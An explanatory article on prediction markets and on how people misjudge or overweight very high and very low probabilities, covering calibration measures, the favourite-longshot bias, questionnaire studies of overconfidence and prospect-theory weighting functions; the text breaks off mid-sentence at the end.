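# Prediction markets and the misjudgement of high and low probabilities

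## How a prediction market works and how its forecasts are judged

A prediction market is an exchange on which people trade contracts whose payoff depends on an uncertain future event, such as an election result, a central bank's decision or the score of a football game. Traders buy contracts they think are underpriced and sell those they think are overpriced, and the resulting price serves as a forecast. People tend to misjudge probabilities near 0 and 1, or to give them the wrong weight when making decisions, and bets on unlikely winners tend to cost more than they are worth. A market should correct such errors, because anyone who spots one can profit by trading against it, but how far it does so depends a good deal on how the contracts and the trading work.

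### The contract and the trade

The basic instrument is the binary contract, which pays $1 if a stated event happens and nothing otherwise. Suppose a contract on a minor candidate winning an election costs 8 cents. A buyer of 100 contracts pays $8. If the candidate wins, the buyer receives $100, a profit of 11.5 times the stake; otherwise the buyer loses the $8. If the true chance of winning is 8%, the contracts are worth $8 on average and the buyer breaks even. If it is 5%, they are worth $5 on average. The price is then only three percentage points too high, but because the price is so low, the buyer loses 37.5% of the stake on average.

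Someone who thinks 8 cents is too high a price can sell, which on today's exchanges usually means buying the opposite contract, "no", at about 92 cents. A "yes" and a "no" together always pay exactly $1, so their prices must add up to roughly $1; if they added up to less, anyone could buy both and keep the difference. The buyer of 100 "no" contracts puts up $92, gains $8 if the minor candidate loses and loses the $92 if the candidate wins. If the true chance is 5%, then before fees that trade earns $3 on average, or about 3.3% of the stake, while a buyer of "yes" at 8 cents loses 37.5% on average. Either side can close its position before the election at the market price at that time.

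Participants in a prediction market trade against one another, with no "house" to set the odds, a difference from ordinary gambling that Lux and Sapozhnikov (2026) stress in *The Wisdom of the Crowds*. The exchange keeps an order book, a list of standing offers to buy and sell. A maker posts an offer, and a taker accepts one already posted. If makers offer to buy "yes" at 7 cents and to sell it at 9, a taker can immediately buy at 9 or sell at 7. The gap between the two prices is the spread, and some firms earn their income from it by posting offers on both sides all day. A website might well display the midpoint, 8 cents, as the price, although nobody can trade at it. A two-cent spread is a quarter of the price of an 8-cent contract but hardly matters for one near 50 cents.

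In parimutuel betting, the common system at racetracks, all stakes go into one pool. The operator takes a cut, and the holders of winning tickets share the rest in proportion to their stakes. There are no standing offers, so bettors learn the final odds only when betting closes, and someone who thinks a horse is overpriced can bet against it only by backing its rivals.

Reading an 8-cent price as an 8% chance also requires assuming that traders are risk neutral, meaning that they care about their average profit and not about the swings around it. In *Prediction Markets*, a survey of the field, Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2004) state this assumption and think it reasonable when people stake small sums. It fails when the event makes traders richer or poorer, as a deep recession would. A dollar is worth more in bad times than in good ones, so the price of a contract that pays in a recession can be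 higher than the probability of a recession implies. They also caution that the "market's expectation" is only a figure of speech and can differ from what the typical participant expects.

Their opening example shows how a market price responds to news. In the summer of 2003, the betting exchange TradeSports listed a contract that would pay $100 if the Pentagon official John Poindexter lost his post by the end of August. Early prices implied a 40% chance. On July 31, within minutes of the first reports that insiders expected him to resign, the price jumped to around $80. It fell back towards $50 as August went on without news of a date, and closed at $96 on August 12, when Poindexter announced that he would resign on August 29.

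### From Iowa to Kalshi

The University of Iowa opened the first modern electronic prediction market, the Iowa Electronic Markets, in 1988, with a contract that paid 2½ cents for each percentage point of the popular vote won by George Bush, Michael Dukakis or another candidate. It stayed small because traders could hold positions of no more than $500. Later commercial exchanges included TradeSports and its sister site Intrade, where a single event might attract hundreds of thousands of dollars. On play-money sites such as NewsFutures and the Hollywood Stock Exchange, people traded in virtual currency, in some cases for prizes. Lux and Sapozhnikov blame tight regulation and low volume for the limited success of most of these ventures. Polymarket, which runs on a blockchain, launched in 2020, and Kalshi, an exchange overseen by the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission, in 2021. *Prediction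 markets’ trading volume doubled between May and July* (Radde, 2026) reports that their combined monthly volume rose from $0.8 billion in July 2024 to $53 billion in July 2026. Such totals somewhat overstate the money spent. Pew Research Center's *Trading volume on prediction markets has soared in recent months*, an earlier analysis with figures from the same data firm, counts every contract at its $1 face value, so an 8-cent purchase adds a dollar to the total. Most of the trading is on sport, which made up 80% of Kalshi's volume between July 2024 and April 2026. Elections, the subject of much of the older research, are now a small share of trading. *How the 2026 Midterms Played Out on Kalshi and Polymarket* (Radde, 2026) reports that the whole midterm campaign drew $2.7 billion on the two exchanges.

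### Calibration, the Brier score and the calibration slope

A single outcome is weak evidence of whether 8% was a good forecast, so researchers collect many forecasts and test their calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities (or prices) and how often the events happen. If prices are well calibrated, about 20% of all contracts that traded at 20 cents should pay out. Testing low probabilities takes a lot of data. Among 100 unrelated contracts at 8 cents, the expected number of payouts is 8, but there will quite often be only 5 by chance. Among 1,000 such contracts, 50 payouts instead of the expected 80 would be hard to attribute to chance.

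A forecast can be well calibrated without being useful. Suppose it rains in a town on 60 days out of 200. A forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated, but these forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella. A second forecaster gives 90% on 50 of the days, 45 of which are wet, and 10% on the other 150, 15 of which are wet. These forecasts are also perfectly calibrated, and they separate the days when rain is likely from the days when it is unlikely.

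The Brier score distinguishes between them. It is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 90% scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if the event happens and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it does not. Over the 200 days, the forecaster who always gives 30% scores 0.21 and the colleague scores 0.09.

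The Brier score has a serious weakness for the study of longshots, because squaring shrinks small errors. If events happen 5% of the time, a forecaster who gives them a 5% chance can expect a score of 0.0475, and one who gives them 8% can expect 0.0484. The difference of 0.0009 would be too small to notice in most comparisons, yet the same error cost the buyer described above 37.5% of the stake. A market can therefore have an excellent Brier score and still charge so much for longshots that their buyers lose heavily.

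The calibration slope is more sensitive than the Brier score at the ends of the probability scale. It uses log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not: log-odds(*p*) = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)). A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, and the log-odds approach minus or plus infinity as the probability approaches 0 or 1. This spreads out the extreme probabilities that the Brier score squeezes together. The calibration slope is the number by which a price's log-odds must be multiplied to match the log-odds of the observed frequency. At a price of 8 cents, the log-odds are ln(0.08/0.92), or −2.44. A slope of 1.2 makes them −2.93, which corresponds to a frequency of 5.1%.

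| Price | Frequency at slope 1.2 | Buyer's average return at slope 1.2 | Frequency at slope 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8¢ | 5.1% | −37% | 12.4% |
| 30¢ | 26.6% | −11% | 33.7% |
| 50¢ | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| 70¢ | 73.4% | +5% | 66.3% |
| 92¢ | 94.9% | +3% | 87.6% |

A slope above 1 means compression, with prices closer to 50% than the frequencies are, while a slope below 1 means over-extremity, with prices too close to 0% or 100%. The slope captures only errors that are symmetric around 50%, so it can't show on its own whether "yes" contracts are overpriced at every level. Researchers often estimate a constant alongside the slope to detect this.

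### The favourite-longshot bias and its possible sources

The table's column of returns also illustrates the favourite-longshot bias, in which longshots (contracts or bets with a low price) cost too much for how often they win, and favourites (those with a high price) cost too little. For a binary contract that trades on both sides, this is the same as compression, since a "yes" that is overpriced at 8 cents is a "no" that is underpriced at 92. In a race with ten horses, the two can differ. A favourite priced at 30% that wins 33% of the time is underpriced, which fits the bias, but its price is further from 50% than its winning frequency is, so it does not show compression.

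When an event with a 5% chance trades at 8 cents, a buyer may mistakenly believe the chance is 8%. Another buyer may know it is 5% and pay 8 cents anyway, because a small chance of a large gain influences the choice more than its probability warrants. Psychologists call the weight that a probability receives in a person's choice its decision weight, which can be distorted even when the person's belief about the probability is correct.

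The price is a property of the exchange, not of any one person. It can be right even when most traders are wrong, provided that the marginal trader, whose willingness to buy or sell at the current price sets that price, has the chance right. A wrong price also doesn't require anyone to have made a mistake. For example, selling the 8-cent contract earned about 3.3% on average. If the election is a year away, the exchange pays no interest on the money it holds, and a savings account pays 4%, a perfectly informed trader has no reason to sell, and the price may well stay at 8 cents.

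These distinctions limit what each kind of evidence can establish. Questionnaires can show what people believe, choices between gambles with known odds can show how people weigh probabilities, and exchange records show prices. Inferring one from another requires an explanation of how traders with particular beliefs, tastes and budgets produce a particular price, and several such explanations are compatible with an overpriced longshot.

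### The 2004 survey by Wolfers and Zitzewitz

Much of the later debate starts from the survey by Wolfers and Zitzewitz, which put the case for prediction markets to a general audience of economists. It sorts contracts by what their prices can reveal. The price of a binary (or "winner-takes-all") contract reveals a probability. An index contract pays an amount that varies with a number, such as $1 for every percentage point of the vote that Al Gore wins, and its price reveals the average value that the market expects. In a spread contract, the price is fixed and traders bid on the cut-off. A bet that costs $1 and pays $2 if Gore's share exceeds the cut-off is fair only when his share is as likely to be above the cut-off as below it, so the cut-off on which traders settle is the median. A set of binary contracts, one for each possible range of outcomes, reveals nearly the whole distribution,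 though the contracts for the highest and lowest ranges are longshots.

The survey mainly finds that market forecasts are "typically fairly accurate" and beat most moderately sophisticated alternatives. The evidence comes from elections, where the Iowa market did better than large polling organisations, and from film takings, printer sales at Hewlett-Packard and economic statistics. Wolfers and Zitzewitz attribute this accuracy to the way markets reward people for seeking information and for acting on what they truly think, and combine their opinions by a fixed procedure. They do not expect markets to work everywhere, because trade needs a motive and some disagreement, and a market has nothing to combine when the public information is poor. For example, traders in 2003 were as wrong as everyone else about weapons of mass destruction in Iraq.

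Most of this evidence concerns the middle of the probability scale. The average error in forecasts of a candidate's vote share or a film's opening weekend is almost no help in judging whether contracts at 5 cents pay out 5% of the time. Wolfers and Zitzewitz wrote that people tend to overvalue small probabilities and undervalue near certainties. They noted the favourite-longshot bias in horse racing and a similar pattern in stock option prices, and concluded that prediction markets would probably also perform poorly at predicting unlikely events. "Overvalue" could mean either that people misjudge the probabilities or that they give them the wrong weight when making decisions. The conclusion is also largely an inference from related fields. Their direct evidence was that extreme outcomes for the S&P 500 share index cost more on TradeSports than option prices in Chicago implied.

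Zitzewitz told Chernikova (2026), in *Institutional trading on Kalshi jumped 4,124% in six months*, that one group of institutions makes money by trading against the biases of small traders, such as their overpricing of longshots. He said his impression was that involvement is growing.

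## Questionnaire studies of how people judge very likely and very unlikely events

Psychologists have two main ways of checking whether people misjudge unlikely events. One is to ask people how often something happens and compare their answers with official statistics. The other is to ask people a factual question and how sure they are of their answer, then count how often those who claim to be 99% sure are right. Studies of frequencies usually find that people overestimate what is rare and underestimate what is common, which fits Wolfers and Zitzewitz's remark that people overvalue small probabilities. Studies of confidence, by contrast, usually find that people underestimate unlikely outcomes, because those who are nearly certain are wrong far more often than they expect.

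### Estimates of causes of death

Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978) ran the best-known study of how people judge frequencies, *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*. In one experiment, they gave 74 people, recruited through a student newspaper in Oregon, a list of 41 causes of death and asked how many Americans died of each in a year. To give a sense of scale, they told 40 people that car accidents killed 50,000 a year and the other 34 that electrocution killed 1,000. They dropped four people whose answers were wildly high or low and averaged the remaining answers with geometric means, which reduce the influence of a few huge answers.

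| Cause | Actual deaths per year | Average estimate (told about car accidents) | Average estimate (told about electrocution) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Botulism | 2 | 379 | 88 |
| Tornado | 90 | 688 | 463 |
| Asthma | 1,886 | 769 | 333 |
| Homicide | 18,860 | 8,441 | 3,691 |
| Diabetes | 38,950 | 2,138 | 1,019 |
| Stroke | 209,100 | 10,668 | 4,737 |
| Heart disease | 738,000 | 25,900 | 21,503 |

Heart disease killed 369,000 times as many people as botulism, but the group told about car accidents gave estimates for the two that differed by a factor of only 68. That group tended to overestimate causes with fewer than about 800 deaths a year and underestimate those with more, while for the other group the dividing line was around 250. The number people heard at the start clearly affected their answers, since those given the larger one made higher estimates for 34 of the 41 causes. The researchers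 suggested that people may start from a figure they have in mind and adjust it too little.

In another experiment, 111 students and 77 members of the local League of Women Voters, whom the researchers considered some of the best-informed citizens in town, compared pairs of causes of death and said which was more common and by what factor. Most could pick the more common cause when it killed more than twice as many people, but they estimated the factor badly. Asthma killed 920 times as many people as botulism, but the students' average answer was 1.5 times. They thought accidents killed 25 times as many people as stroke, when stroke killed nearly twice as many as accidents. Among the League members, the judged ratio rose only about fivefold when the true ratio rose tenfold. The students also greatly overestimated some ratios, judging that car accidents killed 356 times as many people as diabetes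 when the true factor was 1.4.

The researchers repeated the exercise with English words and with occupations. When the true ratio increased tenfold, the judged ratio increased slightly more than tenfold for words, so there was no compression, and about sevenfold for occupations. This makes it unlikely that people simply avoid writing large numbers. Lichtenstein and colleagues thought exposure might explain the difference, because people read thousands of words a day, meet workers in fewer occupations, and have little experience of death. If so, compression should be strongest for the subjects people know least about.

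The study's implications for an 8-cent contract are less clear. About 205 million people lived in the United States at the time, so the chance that a randomly chosen American would die of heart disease in a given year was 0.36%. Every cause on the list was a longshot in this sense, and participants badly underestimated the most likely ones. Their estimates imply a price of about a thirtieth of the true value for a contract that pays $1 if a randomly chosen American dies of heart disease within the year. The estimates were compressed towards the middle of the list rather than towards 50%, so the study doesn't show that people overestimate small probabilities in general.

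### Whether drama matters

Lichtenstein and colleagues also found that, among causes that killed similar numbers of people, participants gave higher estimates for dramatic deaths, such as those from homicide, tornadoes and floods, than for quiet ones, such as those from diabetes, asthma and stroke. The local newspaper was similarly slanted. Over 184 days it reported 9.6 times as many homicides as suicides, although homicide was 23% less common. The researchers linked the coverage to the estimates through the availability heuristic, the idea that people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Warning participants about this source of error did not help them when they tried to improve their earlier answers. Those who were warned succeeded 53.8% of the time, and those who were not succeeded 52.4% of the time.

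If people generally overestimated dramatic risks, that would help predict which longshots are overpriced, namely the vivid ones that fill the news. Pachur (2024), in *The perception of dramatic risks*, tested this on the original data and on two later replications, with 45 participants in Germany and 85 in Switzerland. News coverage exaggerated dramatic deaths in all three datasets. People's estimates did so only in the original data, where the evidence favoured a difference between dramatic and quiet causes by about 8 to 1. Across all three datasets together, the evidence favoured no difference by about 7 to 1. Most of eight further datasets, which had estimates but no measure of news coverage, also showed no sign of the effect. The deaths people could recall among their friends, relatives and acquaintances predicted their estimates much better than news coverage did.

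Pachur's analysis compares the order in which people ranked the causes of death with the true order, so it does not show whether they overestimate rare causes. Someone who put all 41 in the right order but thought that botulism killed 400 people and heart disease 25,000 would get a perfect score.

### How often people are right when they are nearly certain

In *Knowing with Certainty*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1977) studied how often people are right when they are extremely confident. In one experiment, people chose the more common of two causes of death and then stated the odds that they were right. Odds of 100 to 1 correspond to a probability of 99%, but people who gave those odds were right only 73% of the time. Even at odds between 10,000 to 1 and 1,000,000 to 1, they were right only 85% to 90% of the time. Some participants may not have understood odds, so the researchers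 gave another group a 20-minute lecture on how odds relate to probabilities. This group still gave odds of 50 to 1 or longer when about 4 to 1 would have been accurate.

To test whether participants meant the odds they gave, the researchers also offered them a bet on every answer to which they had given odds of at least 50 to 1. The bet was fair if their answers were as reliable as those odds implied. Of 42 people, 39 were willing to bet, and together they would have lost more than $140. When the researchers went on to play the betting game with a new group, 13 of 19 people accepted. They had got 12% of the relevant answers wrong, whereas odds of 50 to 1 imply an error rate of about 2%. The researchers did not collect the losses.

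In a prediction market, errors like these would produce the reverse of the favourite-longshot bias. A trader who is right only 73% of the time when 99% sure will pay 95 cents for a contract worth 73 cents. If such traders set the price, favourites would cost too much and longshots, on the other side of the trade, would cost too little.

People also misjudge probabilities in questions that aren't about death. Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips reviewed the research in *Calibration of Probabilities* (1976) and reported overconfidence in most tasks. They found it particularly pronounced when people estimated a quantity, such as the cost of a project, by giving a low value with a 1% chance that the truth lay below it and a high value with a 1% chance that the truth lay above it. The truth should then fall outside the range 2% of the time, but in the studies they reviewed it did so 20% to 50%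 of the time. If these people had priced a set of binary contracts covering all possible outcomes, they would have priced those for the highest and lowest outcomes much too low.

### Hard questions and easy ones

Overconfidence is greatest on the hardest questions, shrinks as they get easier, and turns into underconfidence on very easy ones. Psychologists call this the hard-easy effect. It might well matter for near-certainties in a market, because underconfidence on easy questions would leave favourites underpriced.

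Some of the effect follows from the way researchers sort the questions. Suppose someone answers 200 questions, is 75% sure of every answer, and gets 150 right, which is perfect calibration. A researcher then separates the 100 questions that turned out to be harder, of which the person got 60 right, from the 100 easier ones, of which the person got 90 right. The person now looks overconfident by 15 points on the hard questions and underconfident by 15 points on the easy ones. To avoid this, the person would have had to know in advance which questions were hard.

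A related objection is that researchers pick too many tricky questions. Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips themselves gave the example of asking whether potatoes are native to Ireland or Bolivia. Most people have a sensible reason for their wrong answer, and a test with many such questions will make them look overconfident even if their confidence is about right across the questions they meet in daily life. Harvey (1997) reviewed this debate and concluded that some overconfidence remains when questions are chosen more representatively.

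### How random error can produce both patterns

One kind of study suggests compression and the other over-extremity, but Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994) showed in *Simultaneous Over- and Underconfidence* that both can appear in a single set of answers. They assumed that people's underlying judgements are perfectly calibrated, but that people make random errors when stating them. The stated answers then look compressed or over-extreme depending on how the researcher averages them.

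Suppose a forecaster judges 300 events, of which 100 have a 10% chance of happening, 100 have a 50% chance and 100 have a 90% chance. The forecaster can answer only 10%, 50% or 90%, and usually chooses the correct probability but sometimes chooses the next one up or down.

| True chance | Answered 10% | Answered 50% | Answered 90% | Average answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75 events | 25 | 0 | 20% |
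| 50% | 25 | 50 | 25 | 50% |
| 90% | 0 | 25 | 75 | 80% |
| **Share that happened** | **20%** | **50%** | **80%** | |

A researcher who groups the events by their true chance reads along the rows. The forecaster's average answer for events with a 10% chance is (75 × 10% + 25 × 50%) / 100, or 20%, and for events with a 90% chance it is 80%. Rare events look overestimated and common ones underestimated, as in the study of causes of death. Grouping the events by the forecaster's answer instead means reading down the columns. When the forecaster said 10%, 75 of the events had a 10% chance and 25 had a 50% chance, so about 20 of the 100 happened. When the forecaster said 90%, only 80 did. These answers are overconfident, like those in the studies of people who were nearly certain.

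An answer of 10% for events that happen 20% of the time gives a calibration slope of 0.63, which means over-extremity. If the researcher instead takes the average answer for events that happen 10% of the time, which is 20%, and treats it as the forecast, the same forecaster has a slope of 1.58, which means compression.

*Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence* (2015) explains that the overconfidence comes from a kind of selection. When a belief becomes someone's most confident one, usually the evidence was good and an error also happened to push in the same direction. The most extreme answers therefore contain more than their share of such errors, and the truth is on average less extreme than they are.

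Harvey objected that those who explain overconfidence by random error seem to use the word "overconfidence" for something quite different from what psychologists had set out to explain. The explanation probably wouldn't reassure a trader either, since someone who pays 90 cents for contracts that pay out 80% of the time loses money whether the cause is a systematic bias or random error.

Random error can't account for all the compression in the causes-of-death study either. If it did, sorting the causes by people's estimates instead of by actual deaths should make the low estimates too low and the high ones too high. But among the people told about car accidents, the ten lowest average estimates were all too high and the ten highest were all too low. This suggests that people as a group thought the range was narrower than it was. Averaging over 39 people cancels much of the random error in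 individual answers, so these results don't show whether a single person's estimates would follow the same pattern.

For prediction markets, the relevant calculation is down the columns, because traders see a price and not a true probability, and researchers test calibration by grouping contracts by price. If prices contained the same errors as the forecaster's answers, contracts at 10 cents would pay out 20% of the time and longshots would be underpriced. The overestimation of deaths from botulism therefore doesn't directly explain why longshots are overpriced. A price also combines many people's opinions, and averaging forecasts has its own compressing effect.

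### Weather forecasters and the role of feedback

Some people do much better. The clearest case in the 1976 review is weather forecasters, whom Lichtenstein and colleagues described as quite well calibrated. *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature* (1977) reached a similar conclusion about forecasters in the United States, who gave probabilities for rain and for the day's highest and lowest temperatures. In 1906 W. Ernest Cooke, the government astronomer of Western Australia, was already arguing that every weather forecast should come with a number.

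The likely reason is that forecasters make the same kind of judgement every day and soon find out whether they were right. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance of rain on 73 days in a year. It should rain on about seven of them. If it rains on 15, the forecaster has good reason to suspect that 10% was too low, and can do better the following year. Someone who thinks that botulism kills 400 Americans a year may never find out that the figure is wrong. Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips thought that, at least for temperature forecasts, training, special instructions or the nature of the quantities might also be responsible.

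Expert bridge players and professional oddsmakers, who also get regular feedback, show little or no overconfidence. In a three-year geopolitical forecasting tournament, thousands of people predicted the outcomes of hundreds of events, and their confidence exceeded their accuracy by only about 3%. However, the most confident forecasts were more overconfident than the rest.

Traders get very different amounts of feedback. Someone who bets on sport, which makes up most of the trading on Kalshi, can see hundreds of results in a season, while someone who trades only on presidential elections gets one every four years. Even frequent traders learn little from longshots, because they can easily blame a shortfall in payouts on bad luck.

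### Answers without money at stake

Most of these studies paid people for taking part, not for being right. Participants therefore had little reason to think harder about a question or look for better information, and a wild guess did not lower their pay. A trader who thinks a contract is mispriced has to decide how much to risk on it, and that decision shows how the trader acts on a belief, which questionnaires usually don't measure. Questionnaires about beliefs can't detect differences in decision weights between people who give an event the same probability. They also don't usually show whether people who are unsure of their own judgement, a state economists call cognitive uncertainty, act more cautiously than their stated probabilities suggest.

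People who fill in a questionnaire are also all asked the same questions, while people on an exchange choose what to trade. They are most likely to buy a contract when they think it is worth much more than its price. Their errors are likely to be largest in those cases, for the same reason that the most confident answers in the example contained the most errors. People who trade could therefore be more overconfident about the contracts they buy than a survey of the same people would suggest. On the other hand, traders who are wrong too often lose money and may give up, and people who doubt their judgement can stay out. In the small betting experiment by Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, six of the 19 people turned the bet down. A questionnaire gives their answers the same weight as those of the 13 who accepted, but on an exchange only people who trade or post offers affect the price.

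## Choice experiments on how people weigh small and large probabilities

Experimenters can separate decision weights from beliefs by telling people the odds. Someone choosing between $3 for certain and an 80% chance of $4 doesn't have to estimate the probability, so the choice depends only on how much the two sums and the 80% matter to that person. Researchers measure this by finding the gamble's cash equivalent, the sure sum the person finds exactly as attractive. Someone who is indifferent between $14 and a 5% chance of $100 values the gamble at 14% of its prize, although it pays only 5% of the prize on average.

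The 14% only approximates the decision weight, because $100 may matter less than 100 times as much as $1. If v(x) is the value a person places on x dollars and w(p) is the weight they give a probability p, then being indifferent between a sure $14 and a 5% chance of $100 means that v(14) = w(0.05) × v(100). Researchers can't work out both functions from one answer, so they vary the prizes and the probabilities and estimate the two together.

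### Prospect theory and its weighting function

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky built a general account of such choices in *Prospect Theory* (1979). They asked people hypothetical questions about sums in Israeli pounds. When the choice was between 5 pounds and a 0.1% chance of 5,000, which are worth the same on average, 72% took the gamble. When the same sums were losses, 83% chose the certain loss of 5 pounds. In both cases most people chose as if the 0.1% chance were larger than it was, which would help to explain why people buy both lottery tickets and insurance.

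High probabilities seemed to count for too little. In one of Kahneman and Tversky's questions, 80% preferred 3,000 pounds for certain to an 80% chance of 4,000, which is worth 3,200 on average. When they divided both probabilities by four, 65% preferred a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000. The second probability was four-fifths of the first in both questions, so the fall from certainty to 80% must have made the gamble less attractive than the fall from 25% to 20% did. When the probabilities were tiny, people mostly chose the larger prize. Although 86% preferred a 90% chance of 3,000 to a 45% chance of 6,000, 73% preferred a 0.1% chance of 6,000 to a 0.2% chance of 3,000.

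Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, then measured the weights. They recruited 25 graduate students at Stanford and Berkeley and paid each a flat $25 for three one-hour sessions. A computer displayed a gamble, its average payoff and seven guaranteed amounts, and the student chose between the gamble and each amount. It then offered seven more amounts around the point where the student had switched, which gave a fairly precise cash equivalent for the gamble.

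| Gamble | Average payoff | Median cash equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| 1% chance of $200 | $2 | $10 |
| 5% chance of $100 | $5 | $14 |
| 10% chance of $200 | $20 | $20 |
| 50% chance of $100 | $50 | $36 |
| 90% chance of $200 | $180 | $131 |
| 95% chance of $100 | $95 | $78 |
| 99% chance of $200 | $198 | $188 |

To summarise the weights, Tversky and Kahneman used a formula with a single parameter, g:

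w(p) = p^g / (p^g + (1 − p)^g)^(1/g)

If g is 1, every weight equals its probability, and as g falls the curve bends further from a straight line. The median estimate of g for gains was 0.61. For a 1% chance, p^g is 0.01^0.61, or 0.060, and (1 − p)^g is 0.99^0.61, or 0.994. Their sum, 1.054, raised to the power 1/0.61 is 1.090. The weight of a 1% chance is therefore 0.060/1.090, or about 5.5%, and the weight of a 99% chance is 0.994/1.090, or about 91%.

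Tversky and Kahneman thought the formula fit reasonably well between 5% and 95%. They warned that people may greatly overweight a very small probability or ignore it, so the figures for 1% and 99% are less reliable. Still, the students' cash equivalents for a 1% chance of $200 and of $400 imply weights of about 7% and 5%.

### Prelec's function

Prelec (1998), in *The Probability Weighting Function*, proposed another formula with one parameter:

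w(p) = exp(−(−ln p)^a), with a between 0 and 1

Prelec derived the formula from an assumption about choices instead of picking a curve that happened to fit. Suppose someone is indifferent between $10,000 for certain and a 1/2 chance of $30,000, and also between a 1/2 chance of $10,000 and a 1/6 chance of $30,000. Now suppose the person has to win twice in a row, so that 1/2 becomes 1/4 and 1/6 becomes 1/36, and the smaller prize is adjusted until the person is indifferent between getting it for certain and a 1/4 chance of $30,000. Prelec assumed that the person would then also be indifferent between a 1/4 chance of the adjusted prize and a 1/36 chance of $30,000. Together with some more technical conditions, this assumption leads to the formula.

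The curve starts at zero, rises steeply, flattens in the middle and becomes steep again just before certainty. It crosses the line of correct weights at 1/e, or about 37%, whatever the value of a. Probabilities below that point receive too much weight and those above it too little, and the distortion grows as a falls.

| Probability | Weight, Tversky and Kahneman (g = 0.61) | Weight, Prelec (a = 0.65) |
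|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.5% | 6.7% |
| 5% | 13.2% | 13.0% |
| 10% | 18.6% | 17.9% |
| 50% | 42.1% | 45.5% |
| 90% | 71.2% | 79.3% |
| 95% | 79.3% | 86.5% |
| 99% | 91.2% | 95.1% |

Near zero, even a large proportional change in probability has little effect on its weight. When a is 0.65, one chance in a million has a weight of 0.40%, and two chances in a million 0.48%. Doubling the chance of winning a lottery raises the weight by only a fifth, so doubling the prize would make the lottery much more attractive than doubling the chance of winning.

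Both curves cross the line of correct weights at around a third and give a 50% chance a weight below 50%, so neither shows compression in the strict sense. The data don't clearly favour one formula, but the best combination in *Cumulative Prospect Theory's Functional Menagerie* (Stott, 2006) used Prelec's function. Stott fitted 256 combinations of value functions, weighting functions and rules for random choice to experimental data.

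People might choose longshots because they enjoy risk rather than because they give the wrong weight to probabilities. Economists have tested this possibility with racetrack odds. *Curvature of the Probability Weighting Function* addressed it in the laboratory with series of questions whose interpretation does not depend on how people value money. The answers confirmed the general shape of the weighting curve, which bends one way for probabilities up to about 40% and the other way above that.

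### What the weights imply for a contract

Suppose everyone knows that an event has a 5% chance. Going by the table of cash equivalents, the median student would pay up to 14 cents for a "yes" contract and up to 78 cents for a "no". The two contracts together always pay $1, so their prices must add up to $1. Two such students would never trade with each other, because together they would pay at most 92 cents. Someone who weighs probabilities correctly could sell them "yes" at any price between 5 and 14 cents and make money on average. The price within that range depends on how much money each kind of trader is willing to stake.

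The students could not lose anything in these gambles, but a trader pays for the contract and can lose that money. In other questions, Tversky and Kahneman found that losses weigh about 2.25 times as heavily as equal gains. Suppose a trader considers buying 100 "yes" contracts at 8 cents each. On their median estimates, and counting the value of $1 as one unit, the 5% chance of gaining $92 is worth 7.0 units and the 95% chance of losing the $8 stake is worth −11.9. A trader who thinks of the stake as a possible loss would therefore refuse to buy. Overweighting of small chances produces demand for longshots at 8 cents only if buyers treat the $8 more like the price of a ticket than a possible loss.

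The opposite trade, buying 100 "no" contracts at 92 cents, looks even worse to such a trader, although it is profitable on average. The likely gain of $8 adds 4.9 units of value, and the unlikely loss of $92 subtracts 13.4. Such traders would bet neither on nor against an overpriced longshot, even if they knew exactly what it was worth.

### Why a decision weight need not be a false belief

The students didn't mistake a 5% chance for a 13% chance, because the computer had shown them the probability and even the average payoff. If asked how often the gamble would pay out in 1,000 plays, they could easily have answered 50. Likewise, better information about an event would not change the mind of a trader who knows the odds and overpays for a longshot anyway.

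Outside the laboratory, people aren't told the odds, so they must first judge a probability and then decide how much weight to give it. Errors in the two steps may add up or offset each other. For example, someone who underestimates a 5% chance as 2%, but gives that 2% a weight of 8%, will still pay up to 8 cents for a contract that pays $1 if the event happens.

In at least one study, certainty had a special appeal even for financial professionals considering bets on real events. Tversky and Kahneman offered 156 money managers hypothetical bets on how far the Dow Jones share index would rise the next day. In one problem, 68% preferred a guaranteed $25,000 to a bet that paid $25,000 if the index rose by less than 30 points, nothing if it rose by 30 to 35, and $75,000 if it rose by more. The second problem was identical except that both options paid nothing if the rise was below 30 points.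 This removed the same $25,000 from both options, so it shouldn't have affected the choice, yet 77% now preferred the chance of $75,000.

### Learning the odds from experience

People who learn the odds by watching outcomes often make the opposite choice from people who read a description of the odds. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004), in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, gave 100 students in Haifa problems like those Kahneman and Tversky had used. Half of them read a description of each option. The other half saw two unlabelled buttons, and each click showed one random outcome from that button's option. They could click as often as they liked before choosing which option to play for real money, at 2 cents a point.

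| Choice | Chose it after reading the odds | Chose it after sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of 4 points over 3 for certain | 36% | 88% |
| 10% chance of 32 points over 3 for certain | 48% | 20% |
| 2.5% chance of 32 points over a 25% chance of 3 | 64% | 12% |
| Certain loss of 3 points over a 10% chance of losing 32 | 64% | 28% |

Across all six problems, the two groups' choices differed by 36 percentage points on average, always in the direction consistent with people giving rare events too little weight after sampling. Much of the difference arose because people stopped sampling early. The median number of clicks was 15 per problem, or about seven per button. When one of the buttons had a 10% chance of paying 32 points, 18 of the 25 students never saw it pay. A small sample is also more likely to understate how often a rare event happens than to overstate it. If 1,000 people each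 draw 20 times from an option with a 10% chance, about 392 will see the event fewer than the expected two times and 323 will see it more often.

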